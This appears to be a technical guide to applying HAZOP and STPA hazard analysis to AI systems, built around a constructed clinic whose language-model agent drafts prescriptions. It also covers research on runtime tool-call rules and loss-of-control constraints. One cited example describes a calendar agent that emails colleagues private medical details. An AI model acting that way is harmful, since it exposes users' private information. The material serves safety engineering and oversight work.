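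Combining words mechanically produces pairs like "reverse quantity", which the team can cross out once it has considered whether they could mean something useful. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, gives the example of "as well as flow", which means nothing literally. But a team that asks what else could happen while the liquid is flowing may think of a chemical reaction.

### Adaptations for systems that learn

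*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to extend HAZOP to machine learning. Its method, HILLS, divides a system into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each. The paper applies HILLS to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find a dock and steer itself in.

The top level covers the whole vehicle and is close to an ordinary HAZOP. One node is the flow of data from the camera to the network. "No action" at this node leads to an erratic path, because currents push the vehicle around when it does nothing. One cause is missing sensor data, and the suggested remedies include a second guidance system that uses sound.

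The middle level covers how people build the model, with nodes such as data collection, labelling and deployment. Qi and colleagues redefined several guidewords for it. "Less", which might mean too little water in a chemical plant, here means a smaller amount of data, and "part of" can mean an incomplete definition or setting. They also added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). In one row, wrongly labelled images make the network less accurate, and the remedy is to check the labels. Qi and colleagues call such problems latent hazards because mislabelled images can't damage anything until the vehicle acts on them.

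The bottom level divides the network itself into nodes. Each node is a single layer in a model of up to five layers, or a block of layers in a larger model.

The middle level is the most useful addition, since a diagram of the vehicle would not show who labelled the images. The bottom level is less convincing. One row has the deviation "imprecise extracting", the cause "less layers" and the remedy "using deeper layers". This is advice on improving a network and doesn't help anyone work out when the vehicle might hit something. Qi and colleagues expect problems to be easier to fix at the higher levels, and they allow a team to skip the bottom one if it has already dealt with every hazard. They also had trouble connecting the levels. Their main technique links rows that share a guideword, which works only if the analysts chose the same word for the same problem. The paper demonstrates HILLS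 on a single vehicle and doesn't test whether it finds more than an ordinary HAZOP would.

For a robot that works next to people, the difficulty is instead to state the intent precisely enough to see a departure from it. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes the intent from diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a notation that software engineers already use. Each task has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, postconditions, which must be true when it ends, and invariants, which must stay true throughout. The analyst then applies the guidewords to each condition and to each message between person and robot.

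One of Guiochet's robots is a walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. One precondition for this movement is that the battery has enough charge to finish it and help the patient sit down again. With the guideword "no", the robot starts on a weak battery and stops halfway, and the patient may fall. With "other than", the battery is fine but the robot registers it as low and doesn't start, which only confuses the patient. Standing up has nine such conditions, and applying six guidewords to each gives 54 deviations.

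Guiochet reports figures for the walking frame and two factory robots. The totals below combine the deviations from conditions and from messages.

| Robot project | Deviations considered | Judged meaningful | Led to a recommendation | Distinct hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS (factory) | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| MIRAS (walking frame) | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI (factory) | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

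Each study took one analyst less than half a month. On the walking frame, HAZOP-UML found all six hazards from an earlier preliminary analysis and ten new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The comparison comes from the method's own developers, and a longer second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, but the new hazards are real and took modest effort to find. The studies were quick partly because one person filled in the worksheet and experts checked it afterwards. A clinic that worked this way might lose the conversation in which a doctor notices the inhalers.

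The most recent proposal comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) combines HAZOP with fault trees, LOPA and FMECA, which is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is. It applies them to a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors.

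The problem of drift shows how the four methods fit together. The HAZOP worksheet has a row for drift, which means the vehicle's performance gets worse as the factory changes around it. In the fault tree, drift is one cause of a control failure that leads to a collision. The LOPA starts from a navigation error caused by drift and lists the safeguards against a collision. One is an anomaly detector, which Chambers warns may fail at the same time as the main AI if developers trained both on similar data. The fault tree shows a similar risk. Poor training data appears under both path planning and obstacle detection, so one mistake could disable both.

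The FMECA shows how an analyst's scores can mislead. Chambers multiplies severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, each apparently on a scale of one to ten. An attack on the vehicle's sensors gets the maximum severity, 10, but its product is 160, lower than the 168 for a planning fault that causes slow routes and erratic movements.

Chambers also adds guidewords, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence", "bias amplification" and "drift". They are easy to understand and will remind a team of problems that AI specialists already know about. But a vague guideword like "other than" can lead a team to problems nobody had listed, while "bias amplification" is already a deviation, which the team is supposed to find for itself. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) criticises an example in the standard for the same reason,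 because its guidewords for a train-yard procedure are really deviations. A sensible compromise is to run the standard guidewords first and use the AI-specific ones as a checklist at the end. "Drift" probably belongs in the main list, because a team that thinks about one request at a time can easily overlook slow change.

The worksheets are conceptual and cover only AI-related hazards, not hardware faults. Chambers calls the approach an initial step that could help with simple AI systems. The approach is not HSE policy. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI.

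Few people have applied HAZOP to language models. Gutfraind and Bier list it among the strategies for making systems built on these models safe, but nobody seems to have published a full HAZOP of such a system. Some researchers instead use language models to draft HAZOP worksheets. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) did this for a portable water production system in *AI-assisted HAZOP*.

### The design-intent objection

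An obvious objection to using HAZOP on a learned model is that it isn't clear what intent the model could depart from. Nobody chose the individual numbers inside a neural network the way an engineer chooses the diameter of a pipe.

The usual reply is that the intent belongs to the task. The clinic can say what the drafting step is for without knowing the model's internals, and IEC tells teams to choose nodes whose intent they can state. HAZOP already treats people this way, though they aren't designed either. A pharmacist's job has a purpose, so a team can ask what happens if a check comes late or covers only part of a draft.

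A team can write Guiochet's conditions for the clinic's drafting step. A precondition is that the agent has the patient's latest hospital letter. A postcondition is that there is either a draft at the current dose or a referral to a doctor. An invariant is that the agent never approves a prescription itself. The team can apply guidewords to each condition in the same way even if the supplier replaces the model with a completely different one.

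This reply works for an agent with a defined job, but much less well for a general-purpose chatbot, where one user wants a poem and the next wants advice on a lease. The intent "be helpful" is too vague for a team to say what the guide words "part of" or "other than" would mean. A HAZOP could still cover the parts around the model, such as the age check or the procedure for passing on an emergency, but it would reveal little about the conversations themselves.

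Even with a clear task, the cause column is less useful for a learned model. The cause of a pump stopping usually points to the repair, but "model error" doesn't identify what to fix when an agent picks the wrong dose. The team can instead list the conditions that make the error likely, such as two conflicting doses in a record, and test for them. Otherwise it has to rely on safeguards outside the model.

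A learned model also tends to depart from its intent some of the time, and a worksheet row doesn't show how often. If the clinic's agent drafted 800 renewals a day and got one dose in a thousand wrong, the pharmacists would see about four wrong doses in a five-day week. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states the requirement as a rate. It uses HAZOP and fault trees to break a safety target for a whole system down into requirements for its learned parts, then estimates how likely an image classifier is to misclassify a random input, taking into account which inputs it will meet in use. The clinic could similarly estimate its agent's error rate by testing it on a representative sample of past requests.

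The objection is therefore a good reason not to run a HAZOP on a network's internals, as the bottom level of HILLS illustrates, but it doesn't rule out a HAZOP of a well-defined task that a network performs.

### How a HAZOP goes wrong

The most common complaint is that the worksheet has too many rows. If the clinic used 12 nodes, five parameters and all 11 guidewords, it would have 660 combinations, which would take 55 hours at five minutes each. In Guiochet's SAPHARI project, only about 3% of the deviations led to a recommendation. The New South Wales Department of Planning acknowledges that the work becomes tedious and advises keeping sessions to half a day. Fatigue is easy to see in a worksheet because the entries get shorter towards the end, the same cause appears in row after row, and whole pages have no actions.

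The leader can reduce the work by choosing the useful combinations in advance, which the standard now recommends. Primatech adds that the team must be free to suggest others, partly because American regulators may penalise a company that keeps participants out of this step. The team can also save time by recording only the rows that need action. The department accepts this in most cases if the team still writes down the safeguards it relied on, because otherwise someone may later remove one without knowing what it was for. At the clinic, a manager who saw no reason for the second check of the record might switch it off to save a few seconds.

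Vague nodes cause the opposite problem. Some companies merge pipes and vessels into "super nodes" to save time, but Primatech warns that teams may then miss scenarios. If the clinic had a single node called "AI agent", with the intent "process requests safely", nearly every deviation would become "the agent makes a mistake", and every action would be "improve the model". When a worksheet looks like this, the team should split the node until each part has an intent that someone could check. There is no single correct way to divide a system. Primatech expects different divisions to produce equivalent results, but notes that nobody has proved this.

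A team can also leave out a node. The clinic's four nodes follow a request to the pharmacist, but the agent refers unclear requests to a doctor, and the doctors' queue is not one of the nodes. The worksheet therefore has no row for a referral that sits unread for a week, although the patient's medicine could run out in that time (H-2). The omission is hard to spot because the worksheet looks complete. IEC suggests a final common-sense check against a list of general topics. The clinic could also trace a few real requests from start to finish and check whether any passes through a step that the diagram omits.

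Interactions between nodes are the hardest to catch, because the team looks at one node at a time. Two of the clinic's six rows rely on the pharmacist's check as their only safeguard, and the last row describes a day when that check is likely to fail. Each row is reasonable alone, but none covers a wrong dose that arrives on the day after a holiday. The team would miss a similar interaction if the agent also summarized the record to help the pharmacist check the draft. An agent that had misread the dose would put the wrong figure in both the summary and the draft, so the pharmacist would find no mismatch.

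The signs of this problem in the worksheet are consequences that stop at the edge of a node ("the draft is wrong") and a safeguard that appears in many rows. The team can count how many rows depend on each safeguard, then treat the most common one as its own node and ask what would make it fail. This helps, but the standard warns that teams may not follow every consequence through a highly interconnected system and may need a more rigorous analysis. For the clinic, the obvious next step is to examine who controls whom.

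## Running STPA on an AI system

Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brakes to teach the four steps of STPA. The same steps work for the constructed clinic, because a pharmacist approving a draft and a computer applying brakes both act on information that may be wrong or out of date.

### Step one: turn the hazards into constraints

The clinic has already linked its four hazards to its losses, so it only has to write the constraints. The handbook's rule is to invert each hazard:

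- **SC-1:** Every approved prescription must suit the patient's current condition and other medicines. [H-1]
- **SC-2:** The clinic must decide on each request before the patient's medicine runs out. [H-2]
- **SC-3:** Only people with a right to see a patient's record may be able to read it. [H-3]
- **SC-4:** Differences in decisions and waiting times must reflect clinical need. [H-4]

The numbers in brackets let anyone trace a constraint back to a loss. SC-1, for example, leads through H-1 to L-1 (harm to a patient) and L-4 (suspension of the service).

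The team should also write constraints that apply when prevention fails. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, gives two constraints for the same hazard in an online service. Users must be able to reach the service, and if they can't, the engineers who handle incidents must be notified. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a similar pair for an advanced AI model. The model's safeguards must match its capabilities at all times, and if they fall behind, the system must detect this and either upgrade them or restrict the model.

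The second constraint for H-1 is that the clinic must find and correct any approved prescription that doesn't suit the patient before the patient takes the medicine. To meet it, the managers need to know who could recall a prescription once it has gone to an outside pharmacy.

The handbook advises against naming a solution at this stage. For example, writing "A second pharmacist must check every dose" would commit the clinic to an expensive safeguard before anyone knew whether checking was the weak point.

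### Step two: model the control structure

The constructed clinic's control structure has four levels. Managers at the top set the agent's permissions and can pause it. Pharmacists are on the second level and approve or reject each draft. Doctors are on the same level, and a full analysis would cover their control actions too. The agent is on the third level. It submits drafts and refers unclear requests to a doctor. The dispensing system is at the bottom. It is the clinic's software that holds the drafts and sends approved prescriptions to outside pharmacies.

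A higher position in the diagram means more authority, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. An arrow from the managers to the agent shows only that the managers have some way to pause it. In the later steps, the analyst examines whether they would pause it in time.

To work out what feedback each controller needs, the handbook starts from its responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs to know that the aircraft is skidding, and sensors that measure wheel speed can supply that information. The clinic's team does the same for each level:

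| Level | Control actions | What it needs to know | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set permissions, pause the agent | Whether the drafts are safe and the pharmacists have time to check them | Weekly totals of drafts, approvals and complaints |
| Pharmacists | Approve, reject | Whether the drafted dose is right today | The draft, the agent's summary, and the record if they open it |
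| Agent | Submit a draft, refer to a doctor | The patient's current medicines and doses, and when they will run out | The request form, and the record as it stood when the agent read it |
| Dispensing system | None of the six; it carries out the pharmacists' decisions | Which drafts a pharmacist has approved | A receipt from the outside pharmacy |

Comparing the last two columns already reveals three gaps. The managers' totals would look the same even if some approved doses were wrong. As the HAZOP also found, nothing alerts the agent to a letter that arrives after it has read the record. The pharmacists' quickest source of information is a summary written by the agent they are supposed to check.

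The clinic counts "refer to a doctor" as a control action because a referral determines which queue the request joins. This is debatable, since the agent has no authority over doctors. Leveson and Thomas similarly note that a pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but doesn't control it. Misclassifying an action this way usually does little damage, because the team also looks for late and missing feedback in step four.

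The team should keep the first version simple. It can treat the two pharmacists as one controller, and separate them later if they might make conflicting decisions. It can also treat the agent as a single box, although some kinds of AI need a more detailed model, as the next section explains.

### Step three: find the unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to provide it when it is needed, provide it when it is dangerous, provide it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The clinic has six control actions, which gives 24 slots to consider, and the table fills ten of them. Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard.

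| ID | Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Agent | Provided | Submit a draft | A hospital has changed the dose, and the draft gives the old one | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Agent | Not provided | Refer to a doctor | The patient is using up reliever inhalers much faster than before | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Agent | Too late | Refer to a doctor | The patient's medicine will run out before a doctor is likely to reply | H-2 |
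| UCA-4 | Agent | Provided | Refer to a doctor | The record is clear, but the patient filled in the form in poor English | H-4 |
| UCA-5 | Pharmacist | Provided | Approve | A hospital has changed the dose, and the draft gives the old one | H-1 |
| UCA-6 | Pharmacist | Too late | Approve | The draft is correct, but the patient has already run out | H-2 |
| UCA-7 | Pharmacist | Provided | Reject | The draft is correct, and the patient has one day's medicine left | H-2 |
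| UCA-8 | Manager | Not provided | Pause the agent | The agent has started drafting wrong doses after a model update | H-1 |
| UCA-9 | Manager | Provided | Pause the agent | No staff are free to handle renewals by hand | H-2 |
| UCA-10 | Manager | Continued too long | Set permissions | Outside testers have finished their work but can still open records through the agent | H-3 |

Four of the other slots don't apply, because approving, rejecting, submitting and referring are momentary actions that can't go on too long. The team works through the remaining ten, and each can hold several entries or none.

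The context matters most, because approving drafts is the pharmacist's job and is dangerous only in some circumstances. UCA-9 shows why the team should consider even actions that sound safe, such as pausing the agent. The clinic receives 1,000 requests a day, and if nobody can process them by hand, patients will start to run out of medicine, so pausing is a safeguard only if the clinic has a manual procedure to fall back on. UCA-3 covers the problem that the HAZOP missed by leaving out the doctors' queue.

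The context should describe the actual situation. "The pharmacist approves a draft when she thinks the dose is current" is wrong because her belief is a possible cause, which belongs in step four. The team should also keep an entry even if a safeguard exists. It keeps UCA-1 although a pharmacist checks every draft, because STPA assumes the check may fail.

Sometimes an entry matches none of the hazards, which may mean that one is missing. In the exercise by Thomas and colleagues, engineers can roll a service back to its previous version if a new one causes trouble. Rolling back a version that was working properly didn't fit any of the four hazards, so Thomas and colleagues suggested a fifth, that the service can't keep to its release schedule.

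The four types also work for software that has no physical effects. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies them to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include the tool failing to log a call to the model and emailing a report with unresolved errors.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". That claim covers the ways of giving a command but not the contexts, which depend on who takes part in the analysis. A team without a doctor or pharmacist would probably have left out the inhalers.

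Finally, the team inverts each entry into a constraint on the controller. UCA-1 becomes the constraint that the agent must not submit a draft at the old dose when a hospital has changed the dose. But an agent can't comply if it has no information about the change, so the team has to ask how that information could fail to reach it.

### Step four: explain how it could happen

A loss scenario explains either why a controller would act unsafely or why a safe action would fail to take effect. The clinic's team starts with UCA-1, in which the agent submits a draft at an old dose.

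In the constructed scenario, a hospital halves a patient's dose of a heart medicine on Monday after a blood test. Its letter telling the clinic does not arrive until Friday. On Wednesday the patient asks for a renewal. The agent reads the clinic's record, finds only one dose listed and no sign of a problem, and drafts a renewal at that dose. The pharmacist sees the same dose in the record and approves the renewal. The patient collects tablets at twice the new dose (H-1).

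The team works backwards from the draft. The agent submitted it because its process model, meaning its information about the patient, contained the old dose. The only feedback about hospital changes is the letter, which took four days. The agent has instructions to refer unclear records, but this record was clear. The patient probably knew about the change on Wednesday, but the form had no question about it.

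A perfect model would have submitted the same draft, so the cause here is not "model error". Checking the record again at approval, as the HAZOP recommended, wouldn't have helped either, because the letter arrived two days later. Leveson and Thomas insist on tracing missing feedback to its source in this way. In one of their examples, the brakes don't engage on landing because the brake controller has no signal that the aircraft has touched down. The scenario isn't finished until the analyst explains why the signal is missing. For instance, the wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and not turning fast enough.

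The second scenario concerns UCA-5, in which the pharmacist approves the wrong dose. This time the hospital's letter is in the record, but the agent has overlooked it and used the old dose. It is the day after a public holiday, and 1,600 drafts are waiting for two pharmacists, who have 36 seconds per draft. The agent's summary reads, "Stable on this dose for two years, no recent changes." The pharmacist reads it, sees that the draft matches it, and approves the draft (H-1).

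At an error rate of one in a thousand, each pharmacist sees only about two wrong doses in an ordinary week. Opening the letters nearly always confirms the draft, so even a careful pharmacist learns from experience that the summary is enough. The handbook lists overreliance on automation among the reasons people's mental models go wrong, and adds that automation easily confuses people if it behaves differently in a few special cases.

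The pharmacist has little chance to learn otherwise. If an approved dose turns out to be wrong, the patient may fall ill weeks later and go to a hospital, which has no reason to tell the pharmacist. The managers set a same-day target and look at the number of approvals, which will be high even if nobody opens the letters.

The team also needs scenarios in which someone takes the right action but it doesn't work as intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who used a mechanical lock to hold the bomb bay door open. While the lock was on, people in the cockpit gave the command to close the door. It stayed open until the worker released the lock several hours later, then closed and killed him. The clinic's pause button could have a similar flaw. If a manager pauses the agent after discovering wrong doses, the agent stops writing drafts, but hundreds of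 earlier ones may still be waiting for approval.

The scenarios lead to these requirements:

| Requirement | Scenario | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The form asks whether anyone has changed the patient's medicines, and the dispensing system refuses a draft unless the answer is "no" | Late letter | Software limit |
| The agent refers a request if the record shows a recent hospital appointment but no letter | Late letter | Test on past requests |
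| A manager checks each month how long hospital letters take to reach the record | Late letter | Monitoring |
| The pharmacist can't approve a draft without opening any letter that has arrived since the last renewal | Busy queue | Software limit |
| The clinic schedules one pharmacist for every 320 drafts it expects that day | Busy queue | Staffing rule |
| Pharmacists find wrong doses planted among practice drafts, at the speed of a busy day | Busy queue | Test |
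| A manager checks each day how long approvals take, and adds staff or pauses the agent if they are too quick | Busy queue | Monitoring |
| Pausing the agent also holds the drafts already in the queue | Ineffective pause | Software limit |

The staffing rule assumes that a proper check takes 90 seconds, so one pharmacist can do 320 in eight hours. The clinic has two pharmacists, but it would need three for an ordinary day's 800 drafts and five for 1,600. If it bought the agent to save on staff, this requirement may cancel much of the saving, and the managers should know that before they decide how far to rely on the pharmacists' check.

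Monitoring needs a named person to check the dashboard. When Hong and colleagues analysed the controls they had designed for their hiking trail recommendation app, they found their monitoring plan naive. It included a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would check it regularly, notice problems or keep paying attention after too many alerts.

### Thomas's formal scenario method

Step four is the least structured part of the handbook. Practitioners told Thomas that it felt ad hoc compared with the table of unsafe control actions, and beginners sometimes got stuck. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds with a more formal method, which sorts scenarios into four classes according to where control breaks down. For UCA-5, in which the pharmacist approves an old dose, the classes look like this:

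| Class | General form | In the constructed clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The controller receives correct information but acts unsafely | The new letter is in the record, but the pharmacist approves the old dose |
| Unsafe feedback | The information doesn't show the true situation | The letter hasn't arrived, so the pharmacist sees only the old dose |
| Unsafe control path | The controller acts safely, but the process receives the unsafe command anyway | The pharmacist rejects the draft, but a colleague's batch approval includes it |
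| Unsafe process behaviour | The process receives no unsafe command but behaves as if it had | The dispensing system automatically sends out any draft that has waited 48 hours |

The team already had examples of unsafe feedback (the late letter) and unsafe controller behaviour (the busy queue). The batch approval and the automatic release are new. In both, the patient gets the wrong dose even though the pharmacist didn't approve it.

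The team first writes these general scenarios, which is almost mechanical, and looks for general solutions. It then adds details of the design to the scenarios and looks for more specific solutions. Proposing solutions early helps when the design can still change. For example, the clinic could decide never to release a draft without explicit approval, even if no one has yet worked out why the software might release one.

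Thomas illustrates the refinement with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its computer shut down the descent engines while it was still in the air. In the unsafe feedback scenario, the touchdown signal doesn't show that the lander is in the air. Thomas then asks how this could happen if nothing had failed. A working sensor reports a touchdown when it detects enough vibration, so the engineers have to ask what could make the legs vibrate during the descent. The legs vibrate when they unfold, which the engineers would have missed if they had asked only which sensor might break.

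For a language-model agent, the same approach distinguishes a letter that never reached the model from one the model received but misinterpreted. The first problem calls for better data, and the second calls for tests and a check by someone else.

Teams can easily overlook unsafe process behaviour when they rely on being able to undo a change. In the workshop exercise, an engineer orders a rollback and the service receives the command, but nothing happens. Someone may have already applied an emergency fix by hand, and the software blocks the rollback to protect it. The old version may also need something that no longer exists. The clinic should check that it can return to an earlier version of its model, since the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

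The method takes longer to teach and learn than the handbook's version because it has more rules. Thomas says it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform, and that it was quicker in some cases. On one real project, experts took under 15 minutes to answer what might cause a scenario. If the clinic asked this once per class for each of its ten unsafe control actions, the 40 questions would take about ten hours to discuss at that rate. The experts don't have to know STPA. Thomas suggests that people with basic training do most of the work, with an STPA specialist guiding them and experts on the system available when needed.

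Thomas and colleagues report that an STPA at Google took 26 engineer hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that was approved and ready to ship. Thomas also says that the formal method has found previously overlooked scenarios in every application. These reports come from the method's developer and users, so they show that it can be worth the time, but not how much of the benefit comes from the four classes. A clinic doing its first STPA could start with the handbook's version, then use the classes to look for gaps.

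### Enforcing a requirement outside the model

The clinic could put its requirements in the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow them every time. A second model that checks the agent makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Asking a person to confirm every action has the same weakness as the pharmacists' queue, because people get used to clicking "yes".

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes having separate software check each tool call before it runs. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for STD treatment that clashes with a work meeting. Without any attack or tool malfunction, the agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues involved an email that reveals the reason.

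Doshi and colleagues use an adapted form of STPA to derive two requirements. Emails about a change to an event must include only essential details, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about the change. They then turn these requirements into rules precise enough for software to check. The privacy rule governs what information may flow between tools. Details of an event are private to the people invited, anything the agent derives from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. The notification rule governs the order in which the agent uses tools, and requires every change to an event to be followed directly by one email to each person invited.

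The rules work at four levels of strictness. The software can block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask a person to confirm it. Applied to the constructed clinic, they might be:

- **Block:** information from one patient's letters can't flow into a draft or message for another patient. [H-1, H-3]
- **Require:** the agent must read the record again immediately before it submits a draft. [H-1]
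- **Allow:** the agent can tell a patient that their request has arrived.
- **Confirm:** a doctor must choose if the record contains two different doses. [H-1]

To apply such rules, the software needs labels on the data and the tools. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to declare what it can do, whether its data are confidential and how far its output can be trusted. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, which currently has only minimal, optional annotations. The software could then block private data from reaching any tool that sends information outside the organisation, and ask a person when it isn't clear whether something is personal.

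They tested the idea on a formal model of the system. A program searched every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found one that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. This is a stronger result than a good score on a sample of requests, because it covers every sequence within the limit. But it applies to the model rather than to a working agent, since the software to intercept real tool calls was still only planned. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If someone had filed a letter under the wrong patient's name, the clinic's blocking rule would not block it.

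The clinic's two main scenarios show the limits of such rules. Software can block a draft if the patient ticked a box to say that a hospital had changed their medicines, but it can't detect a change that nobody has reported. It can also stop a pharmacist from approving a draft before opening the letter, but a tired pharmacist may open the letter without reading it, so the staffing rule is still necessary.

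Doshi and colleagues accept that such rules will make an agent less autonomous and sometimes less useful, and say that some high-stakes settings may not be suitable for agents. They focus on agents with a specific task because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do anything. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, proposes a similar approach for robots at Amazon, with a safety supervisor derived from an STPA. That framework is also still in development.

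### Mistakes a reviewer can spot

Talented people can produce a poor STPA. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe auditing a government-funded analysis of an important information system. The team was very talented, but the analysis had disappointed its sponsor.

Teams often mistakenly write a cause in place of a hazard, such as "the agent hallucinates a dose". A reviewer can spot this by checking whether the stated hazard names a component. A team that starts from hallucination will study the model and probably miss the case of the late letter, in which the model made no error.

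Teams that know the technology well may also leave out the managers. Their diagram stops at the pharmacist, so every recommendation concerns the software or the person using it. The reviewer should ask who sets each controller's targets, staffing and permissions, and how that person would find out about a problem. Without the managers, the busy-queue scenario would leave out the same-day target and the staffing rule. In some analyses, the top level should also include the company that develops the model, which a later section covers.

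Another sign of an incomplete analysis is a scenario that ends with "the pharmacist fails to notice the error" and a recommendation for more training. The reviewer should ask what the pharmacist could see, what she believed and how much time she had. The scenario is finished when it explains why her decision made sense to her at the time. Analyses of AI systems often stop at "model error" in the same way, and the reviewer should ask what information the model had and why nothing else caught the mistake.

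A team may also list causes, such as "late letter, long queue, misleading summary", without connecting them. Leveson and Thomas call this the most common mistake in step four and warn that it turns the analysis into an FMEA. The scenario has to explain how the causes combine, because a pharmacist with enough time might have caught the misleading summary, and an accurate summary might have been enough on a busy day.

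The reviewer can find gaps by following the numbers in both directions. Every requirement should lead back through a scenario, an unsafe control action and a hazard to a loss, and every hazard should lead forward to something the team has analysed. The standard J3307 requires teams to keep the documents needed for this check. It sets objectives, activities and written results for each part of the four steps (Vernacchia, 2025, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*). In the clinic's table, H-3 and H-4 have only one unsafe control action each, so a reviewer should ask whether the team has thought hard enough about privacy and unfair delays.

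## Adapting STPA to different kinds of AI

In the constructed clinic example, the team drew its agent as a single box with two control actions. That works because the agent has a narrow job and can act only through a few tools. The four steps are harder to apply to other AI systems, and researchers disagree about whether to change the steps or just apply them more carefully.

### Which features of AI cause difficulty

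STPA is harder to apply to AI models partly because developers train their behaviour instead of specifying it. Negri points out that the classical safety standards for machinery assume engineers have fully specified a machine's behaviour at design time. Step two of STPA relies on a milder version of this assumption, because the analyst must describe each controller's control algorithm, the rule it uses to choose its actions. A brake computer's specification contains this rule, but nobody wrote one for a trained model. Some analysts extend the control structure diagram to include the people who choose the training data and goals, because they can examine those people's decisions. Others run experiments on the trained model to find out what it does.

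Opacity mostly affects step four, the search for causes. The analyst can usually find out what information a model received, as the clinic's team did with the late hospital letter, but can't reliably trace how the model turned it into an output. Experiments help here too, since finding that a model fails more often in stronger wind gives the analyst a usable loss scenario, even though it doesn't explain what went wrong inside the network.

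Uncertain capabilities affect steps two and three, because an action that nobody knows the model can take never gets a row in the table. One response is the constraint from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, described earlier, that ties a model's safeguards to its actual capabilities. A deployer can also list every action the agent's tools and permissions allow, including those nobody expects it to take. If the clinic in the constructed example gave its agent a general email tool, "send a message to anyone" would belong in the table even if the agent's instructions mentioned only patients.

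Open-ended outputs make steps one and three difficult, because no team can list every harmful picture or paragraph a model might produce. It helps to narrow the analysis to one deployment, as recommended earlier, and to describe outputs by what happens to them. Slides from SERC (2025), a systems engineering research centre that works for the US Defense Department, do the latter for language models that look up documents before answering. Their scenarios include a malicious user obtaining malicious content, the system producing unacceptable content in response to an innocent prompt, poor output going undetected, and users relying on the system too much or too little. Such a list doesn't depend on the subject of the output, so a team can reuse it for many deployments.

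Attackers mainly affect step four, since an unsafe control action can have a deliberate cause. They also make it riskier to dismiss a scenario as an unlikely coincidence, because an attacker can make the events happen together on purpose. A variant of STPA for security, described below, covers attacks.

### PHASE and its three case studies

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon developed the PHASE guideline (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) from their three case studies. They chose systems that use different kinds of machine learning and give people different roles, and they also needed access to people who develop such systems. The lead author carried out each analysis, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts.

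| | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Storyboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Linear regression, a simple statistical model | Reinforcement learning | Text-to-image models |
| Role of people | A clinician makes the final decision | The device doses the patient without asking anyone | An artist uses the system as a tool |
| Sources of information | Conversations with the developers and a published paper | Regular meetings with two researchers for more than half a year | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants |
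| Unsafe control actions counted | 9 in data preparation, 12 in model development, 12 in clinical use | 17 in the operation of the device | 22 in data preparation, 16 in building the product, 9 in use |

The sepsis system, under development at a Dutch hospital, predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies before doctors suspect it. Doctors were not yet using its predictions when the researchers studied it. One hazard in data preparation was that the training set could include clinical data collected only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on such data could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, which would make it useless as an early warning. An unsafe control action at this stage would be choosing the wrong clinical measurements as inputs.

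For clinical use, the researchers had to draw two control structures for the same model. In one, doctors are free to ignore the alarm, so they sit above the system and the alarm is feedback. In the other, the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, so the system sits above them and the alarm is a control action, which can be missing, false, late or too frequent. Managers at the constructed clinic could make a similar change without noticing, for example by telling pharmacists to approve every draft unless they can justify a rejection in writing.

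The program in the insulin case uses reinforcement learning. It tries different doses, at first in simulation, and learns which ones earn the highest reward. In an artificial pancreas, the program would set the size and timing of each dose, a pump would deliver it, and a monitor would report the patient's glucose level. The patient controls none of this. The unsafe control actions were what an engineer would expect, such as setting too large a dose or delivering it at the wrong time, and none of those in the device itself concerned social or ethical harm.

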